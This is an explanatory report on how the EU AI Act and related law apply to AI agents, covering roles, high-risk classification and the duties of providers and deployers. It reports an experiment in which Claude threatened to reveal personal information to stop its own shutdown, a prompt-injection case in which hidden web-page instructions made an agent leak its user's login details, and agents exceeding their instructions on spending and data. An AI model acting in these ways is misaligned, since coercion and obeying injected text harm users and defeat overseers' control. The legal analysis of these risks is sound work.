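# AI agents that act for users: the EU AI Act, industry norms and liability

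## What AI agents do and who is involved

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and acting on its surroundings, with limited human involvement. People use agents to book travel, answer customers, write and test software, pay invoices and sort job applications. Because an agent sends the email or places the order itself, a mistake can reach other people before anyone has checked it, and someone then has to work out which person or company is responsible. The main EU statute on the subject is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Contract law, product liability, negligence, data protection and the law on access to computers also apply, and technical standards and company policies supply some of the detail.

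### How an agent works

Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. The model alone cannot pay or send anything. Ordinary software around it passes on the instructions, carries out the actions that the model requests and returns the results. Suppose that an accounts clerk asks an agent to settle a supplier's invoice, one of the common uses that Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, catalogue. The work goes as follows:

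1. The clerk types an instruction: pay this invoice if it matches our order. The software sends the text to the model, together with the agent provider's standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model produces a plan. It splits the goal into smaller tasks and puts them in order: read the invoice, find the purchase order, compare the two, pay.
3. The model issues a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the details the tool needs, such as the number of the order to look up. The surrounding software executes the request.
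4. The tool returns a result, perhaps the amount of the order or an error message, and the software adds it to the text that the model receives.
5. The model generates the next step from everything it has received so far. It may call another tool, try again, change the plan, put a question to the clerk or report that the job is complete.

The cycle of tool call, result and next step repeats until the task ends or something stops it. Since the software executes every tool call, a company can add a spending limit, a request for confirmation or a log entry at that point.

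A plain chatbot stops once it has produced an answer, and a person then decides what to do with it. Nannini and colleagues regard calling outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. They also look for a system that plans, takes intermediate steps without separate approval, changes something outside itself, and adjusts to results. The line is not sharp, because a chatbot that searches the web also calls a tool, and some agents ask for confirmation of every action while others complete a long chain without asking. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, accepts in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that people use the term inconsistently. But it sees broad agreement that, at its core, an agent takes in information from its environment and performs actions that may affect that environment.

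Agents can now finish long pieces of work unaided. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The tasks mostly involve software and have answers that a tester can check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, closer to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do than to the work of someone who knows the project. Errands for a private person depend more on unstated preferences, so the time horizon is weak evidence of how often an agent will book the right hotel.

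*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an example of such failures. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude manage an office vending machine, choosing stock, setting prices and trying to make a profit. The agent found drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees prompted it to, and ended the month at a loss. A later version with newer models did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Models have improved a good deal since then. The case is interesting for lawyers because the losses built up over a long run of actions, with no single faulty output behind them.

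### The parties

Several companies usually stand behind one agent, and others meet it from outside.

- The model provider supplies the general-purpose AI model on which the agent runs. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all supply such models.
- The agent provider puts the finished agent on the market under its own name. In the AI Act's vocabulary it is the provider of the AI system.
- The deployer is a person or body that uses the agent under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.
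- The user is the person who instructs the agent and for whom it acts.
- The tool or website operator runs the software that the agent calls or the site that it visits, for example a payment service or an airline's booking page.
- A third party is anyone else the agent deals with or affects. The term takes in tool and website operators, sellers, and people whose names merely appear in an email.

In the invoice example, the clerk is the user, the clerk's employer is the deployer and the supplier is a third party. The employer need not understand or control the technology to be the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), authority over a system means responsibility for deciding to use it and for how it is used, and employees who follow instructions are not separate deployers. Because of the exception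 for personal use, an agent that someone uses for private errands can have a user but no deployer.

One company may fill several of these roles. According to the Commission's guidelines, a business that develops a system in-house and then uses it is both provider and deployer. If a company modifies someone else's generative system, for example with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name, it becomes the provider of the new system, while the first company remains responsible for the original. A model company that sells an agent under its own brand is both model provider and agent provider, and if its staff use the agent at work, it is also the deployer. In the vending-machine trial, Anthropic both supplied the model and set the agent to work.

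### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law. As with toys or medical devices, the company that places a product on the market must first make sure it meets the legal requirements, and public authorities can later check it and order its withdrawal. The Act sets stricter requirements for riskier systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk.

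The EU AI Act bans nine practices outright, including harmful manipulation and social scoring. It imposes the most extensive duties on high-risk systems, which include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses loan applicants, as well as safety components of regulated products such as surgical robots. Lighter transparency duties apply mainly to systems that interact with people or generate content. The Act leaves most remaining systems largely unregulated.

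An agent's risk level under the Act depends on what it is used for, so two agents that run the same loop can face very different duties. Nannini and colleagues place an agent that screens job applicants in the high-risk group, while an ordinary customer-service agent has only transparency duties unless it takes part in decisions on matters such as credit.

The European Parliament and the Council, which together pass EU legislation, added a separate chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act while negotiating over the Commission's 2021 proposal. Providers' duties under this chapter depend on what their models can do, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread widely through society or the market. Two sets of rules therefore usually apply to an agent, one for the model and one for the system built on it.

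The Act has no separate category for agents. The Commission considers the existing definitions broad enough to cover them, but calls its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's structure suits agents well. They think it assumes a system with clear boundaries, a fairly stable level of risk and a neat division of roles between companies, and that agents that adapt as they work weaken each of these assumptions.

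The rules apply in stages. These are the main dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement at national and EU level of the rules that already apply |
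| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas of use (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The two high-risk dates are new. Duties for the listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures the system depends on.

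A high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before those dates comes under the new duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Agent providers update their products often, so many will have to judge whether an update changes the design significantly.

The same amendment gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI, exclusive power to supervise a system when one company or corporate group develops both the system and its underlying model, with exceptions for certain sectors. National authorities normally supervise an agent built on another company's model, unless the agent forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

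### Law, guidance, standards and company policy

Rules about agents vary in how binding they are. Binding law includes national statutes, court decisions and EU regulations such as the AI Act. Breaking it can lead to fines, orders or claims for compensation.

Official guidance sets out how an authority interprets the law. The Commission states in its transparency guidelines that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company may therefore depart from the guidelines and still comply with the Act, but it takes a risk because member states must take Commission guidelines into account in their rules on penalties and enforcement.

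Technical standards turn legal requirements into specifications that engineers can follow and auditors can test. Companies choose whether to follow them, but once a harmonised standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

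Codes of practice are easy to confuse with standards. The Commission helped produce a code for general-purpose models and presents it as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but providers sign it voluntarily, and signing brings no presumption of compliance.

Company policy is what a business decides for itself, such as having its agent ask before every purchase. The business can usually change the policy when it likes, unless it has promised otherwise in a contract or the law requires the same thing.

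Three more terms used in law, guidance and policy need fixed meanings. Accountability means that an identifiable person or company must answer for what an agent did and bear the consequences. Consent is a person's free, specific and informed agreement to something that affects them, such as a use of their data. Auditability means that someone can reconstruct from records what an agent did, when, and on whose instruction. The AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, do not include accountability or auditability, and they cover informed consent only for people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems.

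### The booking example

Ana is planning a private trip. She asks a consumer agent, meaning one sold to private individuals, to book a refundable flight for under €300. The agent searches for fares, selects a non-refundable one for €740 and pays for it. It also gives Ana's passport details to a reseller and emails her colleague about the trip. She mentioned neither the reseller nor the colleague in her instruction.

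Ana is the user. The agent provider is the company under whose name she obtained the agent, and another company supplies the model. The airline, the reseller and the colleague are third parties. The purchase, the transfer of the passport details and the email were three tool calls.

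## How the AI Act classifies an agent

To find out what the AI Act requires of an agent, a company must answer three questions in order: whether the agent is an AI system, whether the Act prohibits what it does, and whether it is high-risk. The third question causes most of the difficulty. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the fullest official interpretation of it. The Commission published them for comment on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. No final version had appeared by early December, so the wording may still change, and even the final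 text will not bind the courts.

### Whether an agent is an AI system

Under Article 3(1), an AI system runs on machines, works with a degree of autonomy that can be high or low, and may adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input what outputs to produce, such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions, and these can affect its physical or virtual surroundings. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit.

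Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The autonomy element covers both an agent that asks for confirmation of each action and one that completes a long chain of actions alone. Adaptiveness covers an agent that builds up a memory or adjusts to feedback, and influence on an environment covers tool calls. The European Commission reaches the same conclusion more simply in its FAQ on agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and some form of interface, and the Commission counts an interface as a component of a system.

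Some automation falls outside the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), which requires a system to infer. For example, a script that pays every invoice whose total matches a purchase order, under rules a programmer fixed in advance, probably does not infer anything in the Article's sense.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, think the definition misdescribes agents. They compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks with the technical documentation of six AI developers. They see autonomy as a matter of structure, not degree, because a model that produces one answer and stops has a different structure from a model in a loop with tools. In their view, a small, old model with write access to a database can be more of an agent than the most advanced model used only for text. They conclude that lawmakers overlook what controls an agent: its standing instructions, its permissions,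 the isolation of its working environment and the code around the model.

The technical point is sound, but it does not take any agent outside the definition in Article 3(1). A system that runs in a loop still operates with some level of autonomy and still infers its outputs. Any gap would lie in the duties that follow from the definition.

### Whether the Act prohibits the practice

The European Commission considers two of the Act's prohibitions particularly relevant to agents. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both apply only if the resulting distortion of behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to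 cause, significant harm. An ordinary sales agent that recommends its owner's products therefore falls well outside both prohibitions.

The harder cases involve tactics that nobody planned. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in a simulated company, where Claude had access to internal emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. When the emails revealed that managers intended to shut Claude down, it threatened to disclose unrelated personal information, also found in the emails, unless they cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that an agent with a harmless goal can still use harmful means, though not how often deployed agents do so.

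The Commission says providers may need to build safeguards into an agent during design and development so that it does not engage in a prohibited practice. For an agent that negotiates or sells, these could include testing before release for invented deadlines or false statements about remaining stock.

### The two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1), an agent is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an independent body. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data and meets the legal definition of a medical device. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the 2026 amendment to the Act also changed the definition of a safety component.

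Most agents that become high-risk will do so under Article 6(2) and Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III lists particular uses within each of these areas, and an agent is high-risk under the annex only if it is intended for one of those uses. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission reviews it every year and can add uses under certain conditions.

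Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories to show where the Act's duties begin. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, what it does and whose rights its actions affect.

| Category | Typical actions | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | If part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks CVs, schedules interviews | Yes |
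| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Not on this use alone |
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | If it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Qualifies leads, drafts messages, manages advertising | Not on this use alone |
| Research | Searches sources, writes summaries | Usually not, unless it feeds high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Detects faults, restarts and patches services | If used in critical infrastructure |
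| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | Yes, if it qualifies as a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Manages email, schedules meetings, books travel | Not on this use alone |

A single feature can change an agent's classification. A marketing agent that places ordinary advertisements is outside Annex III. But under the European Commission's draft, an agent that targets job advertisements at people of a certain age or educational background is high-risk, because it affects who hears about the vacancy.

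### Intended purpose and the open-ended agent

Annex III refers to systems "intended to be used" in certain ways, so classification depends on the provider's intention. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before it goes on the market, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

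Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a separate concept in the Act. It means use outside the intended purpose that the provider could nonetheless expect.

This works well enough for a product with one job. The maker of a CV-ranking tool knows what customers will do with it. But the maker of a general assistant supplies a browser, a mailbox connection and file access, and the user later chooses the task, which might be sorting holiday photographs or job applications. This left it unsettled, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, whether a provider could escape the high-risk rules by describing its agent's purpose narrowly, or whether authorities could look at how people actually use it.

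Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, authorities should look at all the provider's materials, including contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If these present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose is deemed to include high-risk uses, and the system is high-risk. This applies especially when such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

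A provider cannot exclude a use through a sentence in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote that use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials.

A provider's silence therefore counts against it. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as much-needed clarity, but the paragraph relies on foreseeability to decide what a provider intends, while the Act treats foreseeable use outside the intended purpose as misuse. A provider could argue that the Commission has turned foreseeable misuse into intended purpose. One reply is that broad marketing is itself a statement of purpose, so a company that offers an assistant for any office task has also offered it for sorting job applications. This reply seems stronger when the advertising is specific than when the provider has said little. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

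Before the draft came out, Nannini and colleagues had similarly written that the provider of a general-purpose platform can either exclude employment, credit or healthcare uses by contract and by technical means, or build for the strictest tier it can foresee. Paragraph 12 mainly concerns how providers describe their products and does not expressly require a technical block. A company could therefore keep its documents consistent while leaving the agent fully able to do the excluded work.

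### Exemptions, combined systems and human review

A listed use does not always make a system high-risk. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt a system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, without materially changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
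- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing documents before someone assesses them.

The European Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly. For example, a system that scores or ranks people's applications does more than a procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than preparatory work. The provider assesses whether its own system meets the conditions, but must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can review the result and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

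An agent that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation or reliability. Predicting who will pay the rent on time is profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily. Many agents that assess individuals will therefore not qualify for the exemption, even if their task looks modest.

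In the draft, the Commission also tries to stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. It treats several AI systems as one when together they materially influence a decision about an individual, and it mentions agentic systems that work through linked actions. Suppose one component extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with a job description, and a third ranks the results. The first component might be exempt on its own, but it is not exempt as part of this chain. A procedural function keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the examination of an individual case.

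Two passages of the draft are not quite consistent about agents. Under the first, linked actions count as a single high-risk system only when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. The second excludes from the exemption any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that condition. Read literally, it would remove the exemption from a harmless component merely because the component is part of an agent. The first passage fits Article 6 better, since the Act bases high-risk status on use and has no category for agents.

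Adding a human reviewer does not lower an agent's classification. In the Commission's view, a person's involvement cannot change the provider's intended purpose for a system, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. An agent that drafts a rejection and waits for a manager to click "approve" is therefore in the same tier as one that sends the rejection itself.

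### Four agents

**Ana's booking agent** is an AI system. Buying a non-refundable ticket at more than twice her limit is a bad failure, but nothing in the facts suggests manipulation or the exploitation of a vulnerability. Annex III does not list travel booking as a use. If the provider sells the agent for travel and its materials describe only that use, the agent is not high-risk, and the Act imposes little beyond transparency duties.

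The answer could change if the provider advertised that the agent would also pick the best private tour guide in Lisbon. The European Commission's draft classes an online platform as high-risk if it ranks self-employed service providers for consumers, because the ranking affects those people's access to work. The agent would come close to this example. Under the draft, a tool that compares offers can avoid the classification if it does not in effect select or evaluate the self-employed person behind the offer. An agent that compares the prices of guided tours might therefore avoid it, but one that ranks the guides by their ratings probably would not. Probably few makers of consumer agents have thought of themselves as regulated under the heading of employment.

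**A recruitment agent that ranks CVs** is the clearest of the four cases. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment and selection, and the draft includes an almost identical example: a tool that scores applicants and lists the top five for a recruiter who can overrule it. The tool is high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. No exemption applies, because the agent evaluates candidates and will usually profile them in the process.

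The Commission would exempt a system from high-risk classification if it only schedules interviews, confirms a professional licence against an official register or acknowledges applications. An agent provider that sells ranking and scheduling as one product would have to show that the scheduling is separable, and even then the ranking would remain high-risk. Nannini and colleagues add that scheduling falls within point 4(a) if the agent routes interviews according to applicants' attributes.

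A coding agent sold for writing software is not high-risk, because the Act does not list that use as high-risk. This should hold even if a customer uses the agent to write a CV-ranking program, because that program is a separate system with its own intended purpose.

But coding agents run code and work with files, so a customer could give one a folder of CVs and ask for a shortlist. Paragraph 12 determines whether the provider is responsible for that use. Product materials that describe only software development support the provider's case that it isn't, while a promotional video of the agent sorting job applications would weaken that case. The workplace rules also apply if the provider adds a dashboard that rates programmers by the work they complete with the agent, because point 4(b) covers systems for monitoring or evaluating workers' performance.

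**A general assistant used to screen tenants.** A landlord uploads forty rental applications to a general assistant and asks which applicants are most likely to pay. The draft defines an evaluation of creditworthiness as an assessment of someone's ability and willingness to meet payment obligations, and it counts housing as an essential private service, so this use appears to fall under point 5(b) of Annex III. The agent is also profiling the applicants, so no exemption is available, even though the landlord makes the final decision. If the landlord had asked only for applicants who wanted to move in by March, point 5(b) would not apply.

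Whether the assistant itself is high-risk depends on what its provider said beforehand. There are three main possibilities:

- The provider sells it as an assistant for any task and sets no consistent limits. The assistant is deemed to be intended for high-risk uses and was high-risk before the landlord opened it.
- The terms of service exclude tenant screening, but the website shows a letting agency comparing applicants. The exclusion fails and the assistant is high-risk.
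- Every document excludes the evaluation of people for housing, credit or work, and nothing in the marketing suggests otherwise. The assistant is not high-risk. The landlord has changed its purpose, which can transfer the provider's duties to the person who made the change.

The forty applicants run the same risk in each case.

### Whether risk tiers fixed in advance suit agents

One argument for the existing rules is their breadth. Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers deliberately left out a legal category for agents, and regulated systems by function so that they would not have to rewrite the definition whenever the technology changed. Classification by use also places the heaviest duties on decisions that can deprive someone of a job or a home, and exempts an agent that summarises meeting notes from those duties. The list of uses can grow, and the draft guidelines deal with split systems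 and vague marketing without any change to the Act.

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers agents but object to how it measures risk. An agent's abilities and the harm it can cause depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings, which can change after the provider has settled the classification. For example, connecting an agent to a bank account may make it much more dangerous without changing its stated purpose. The Act then adds no duties to match the added risk.

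Osmond and Jego go further and overstate the problem by arguing that an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable for its developer, which would make any fixed purpose unworkable. A provider cannot predict which ticket an agent will buy, but it knows that the agent can buy tickets if it has supplied a payment tool. Osmond and Jego rely on much the same point when they criticise the UK data protection regulator, arguing that an agent reads too much personal data because a developer failed to restrict its access.

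Of the four cases, the recruitment agent is the strongest argument for the existing rules. Its purpose is known, the harm follows from that purpose, and the high-risk tier applies before any applicant is rejected. More tools would make the agent more capable but would not change the reason to regulate it.

Ana's case supports Gardhouse and colleagues. Her loss came from an agent that could spend €740 without asking, pass on her passport details and write to her colleague. None of these permissions affects its tier. Write access to a company's live database doesn't affect the coding agent's tier either, though it could let the agent do serious damage. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity identifies open-ended code execution as a risk, but the requirement behind that standard applies only to high-risk systems, which do not include ordinary coding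 agents.

A defender of the Act can reply that its tiers were never meant to cover every kind of harm. Ana may have claims under contract or data protection law, and it would be odd to put a travel-booking agent through the same procedure as a medical device for buying one wrong ticket. This reply is fair in the booking case, where the sums are small and the victim knows what happened. It is less convincing for an agent with wide access to a company's systems, because the agent's errors may affect many people who never dealt with it.

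The tenant case is difficult for both sides. Paragraph 12 partly answers the criticism, because a provider can no longer market an agent for everything and disclaim the consequences in small print. It does so by extending the high-risk tier to a product that most people may use for email, or by encouraging providers to write long lists of exclusions that users can ignore.

Gardhouse and colleagues point to recent laws in California and New York that place duties on developers instead of classifying each system. These laws don't depend on guessing how an agent will be used, but they apply only to large developers. A small company could build a tenant-screening agent on someone else's model and not be covered by them, whereas under Annex III the same agent is high-risk regardless of the company's size.

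## Which company carries which duty under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for an agent among the company that supplies the model, the company that sells the agent (the agent's provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). A company with several of these roles has the duties of each. Most duties of the agent's provider and deployer depend on whether the agent is high-risk.

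| Role | Main duties | In force from | Usual supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Article 53, plus Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | AI Office |
| Provider of a high-risk agent | Chapter III requirements, monitoring, incident reports | 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) | National authority, or the AI Office if the same company makes the model |
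| Deployer of a high-risk agent | Article 26 | Same dates | National authority |
| Private user | No deployer's duties | – | – |

### Model providers

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

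For agents, the information that model providers give to companies building on their models matters most. The maker of a recruitment agent usually did not train the model, yet it has to assess the risks of the finished product. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that this information is limited, because a model provider cannot document behaviour that arises only when its model interacts with outside systems the provider does not control.

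Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the Commission designates it, as Nannini and colleagues explain. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

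The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how a provider can meet these duties, and its safety and security chapter covers several features of agents. Signatories must assess the risk that people lose control of a model, and should consider capabilities such as operating autonomously, planning over long periods, evading human oversight and using tools. The Code also covers access to critical infrastructure and interactions with other AI systems. Nugteren notes that it lists collusion and miscoordination (agents with compatible goals getting in each other's way) among the tendencies to evaluate. Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, mentions techniques for safe ecosystems of agents, such as tools for monitoring incidents and ways to identify models.

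The Code offers much less help when agents from different companies interact. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object that the Code acknowledges risks arising between agents but does not explain how to reduce them or whether model providers are responsible for them. They also find it unclear how far a model provider must anticipate the agents that other companies will build.

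Commitment 8 of the Code requires the provider to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies the division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

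An agent provider can become a model provider by retraining a model if the change is large enough, but not merely by writing instructions for the model or connecting tools to it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used in the original training. According to the law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, the company's duties as a model provider then cover only its modification, so it might add details of its new training data to the original documentation.

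### Agent providers and deployers

The provider of a high-risk agent must manage risks throughout the agent's life, check the quality of its data, write documentation and instructions, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before the agent goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment against these requirements. Providers carry out this assessment themselves for most uses in Annex III.

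After the sale, the provider must monitor how the agent performs and report serious incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

Article 26 gives deployers tasks that depend on knowing how an organisation uses the agent. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, make sure the data it supplies suits the purpose, watch for risks and tell the provider about them. A deployer that has reason to think the agent presents a serious risk must stop using it. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk agent in the workplace, and deployers must tell people when an agent listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions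 about them.

The provider of the CV-ranking agent, for example, has to test whether the agent's scores disadvantage older applicants. The employer has to appoint a recruiter who understands the scores well enough to overrule them.

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that the Act leaves addressing malicious misuse almost entirely to model providers, while agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties. They describe a case in which an attacker hid instructions in a web page, and an agent that read the page sent its user's login details to an outside server. The agent provider chooses which tools the agent has and what it can read, so it is often better placed than the model provider to prevent such an attack. The criticism goes too far for high-risk agents, because Article 9 requires their providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it is much stronger for the many agents outside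 the high-risk tier.

### Private users

Ana uses her booking agent privately, so she is not a deployer. Article 2(10) also exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The company that sold Ana the agent is not its deployer either, because she decides when to use it and for what, so nobody has a deployer's duties for her agent.

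This makes little difference to the flight booking, because Article 26 covers only high-risk agents and Ana's booking agent is not high-risk. It would matter more if she used a clinical agent at home that counted as a high-risk medical device. A clinic using the same agent would have to put a competent person in charge, watch for warning signs and report problems to the provider, but Ana would have none of these duties.

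The exception is reasonable because few people would accept a legal duty to supervise their own software. But the Act does not assign the deployer's tasks to anyone else. The provider must still monitor the product after sale, and may depend on information that customers are not required to provide.

### How a company becomes a provider

A company can acquire a provider's duties for an agent it did not build. Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, this happens when a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party does one of the following:

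- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Schnurr (2026) gives an example of a changed purpose in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. A company licenses a general chat system and builds a tool that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, then returns a ranked shortlist. The company is now the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though it has not altered the chat system.

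Ordinary office use is harder to classify. HR staff might ask a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, but still rank applicants themselves. University teachers might use it to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade by hand. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. CERRE, which published the paper, is a think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in a high threshold, but the examples are realistic.

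Agents add another difficulty because they may move into a high-risk area without anyone choosing that use. For example, a manager might tell an office agent to clear the backlog in the recruitment inbox, and the agent might rank the applicants and reject the bottom half. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, but leaves open who should be responsible.

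The draft guidelines on intended purpose partly settle which company has the duties. If the provider sold the agent for any office task, the agent was already high-risk and the provider already had the duties. If the provider clearly excluded recruitment, the employer seems more likely to have them, since it gave the agent the inbox and the instruction. But Article 25 requires that someone "modify the intended purpose", and one vague instruction is weak evidence of that.

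Read literally, the Act could also impose all the duties of a provider on a private individual who asks a general assistant to rank applicants for a spare room. This is because Article 2(10) exempts private individuals only from deployers' obligations, and Article 25 applies to any "other third-party". An authority would probably avoid that reading, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

When Article 25 applies, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must help the new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies this help as technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

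Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Schnurr notes that this paragraph has no opt-out for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use, so a company that can refuse help under another paragraph might still owe it under this one. The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

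### When a change is a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. According to Schnurr, general EU guidance on product rules allows the company to reuse tests and documents for anything the change does not affect.

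Whether a later change counts as a substantial modification therefore depends largely on what the provider documented at the start. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) confirms that changes the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. A provider can either assess a wide range of future changes at the start or repeat the assessment more often later.

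The table applies the analyses by Nannini and colleagues and Schnurr to common changes in a high-risk agent.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses a tool from a documented list, or uses information from the current session | No, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented this |
| The agent updates its model from users' feedback | Not within limits set in the initial assessment; beyond them, possibly |
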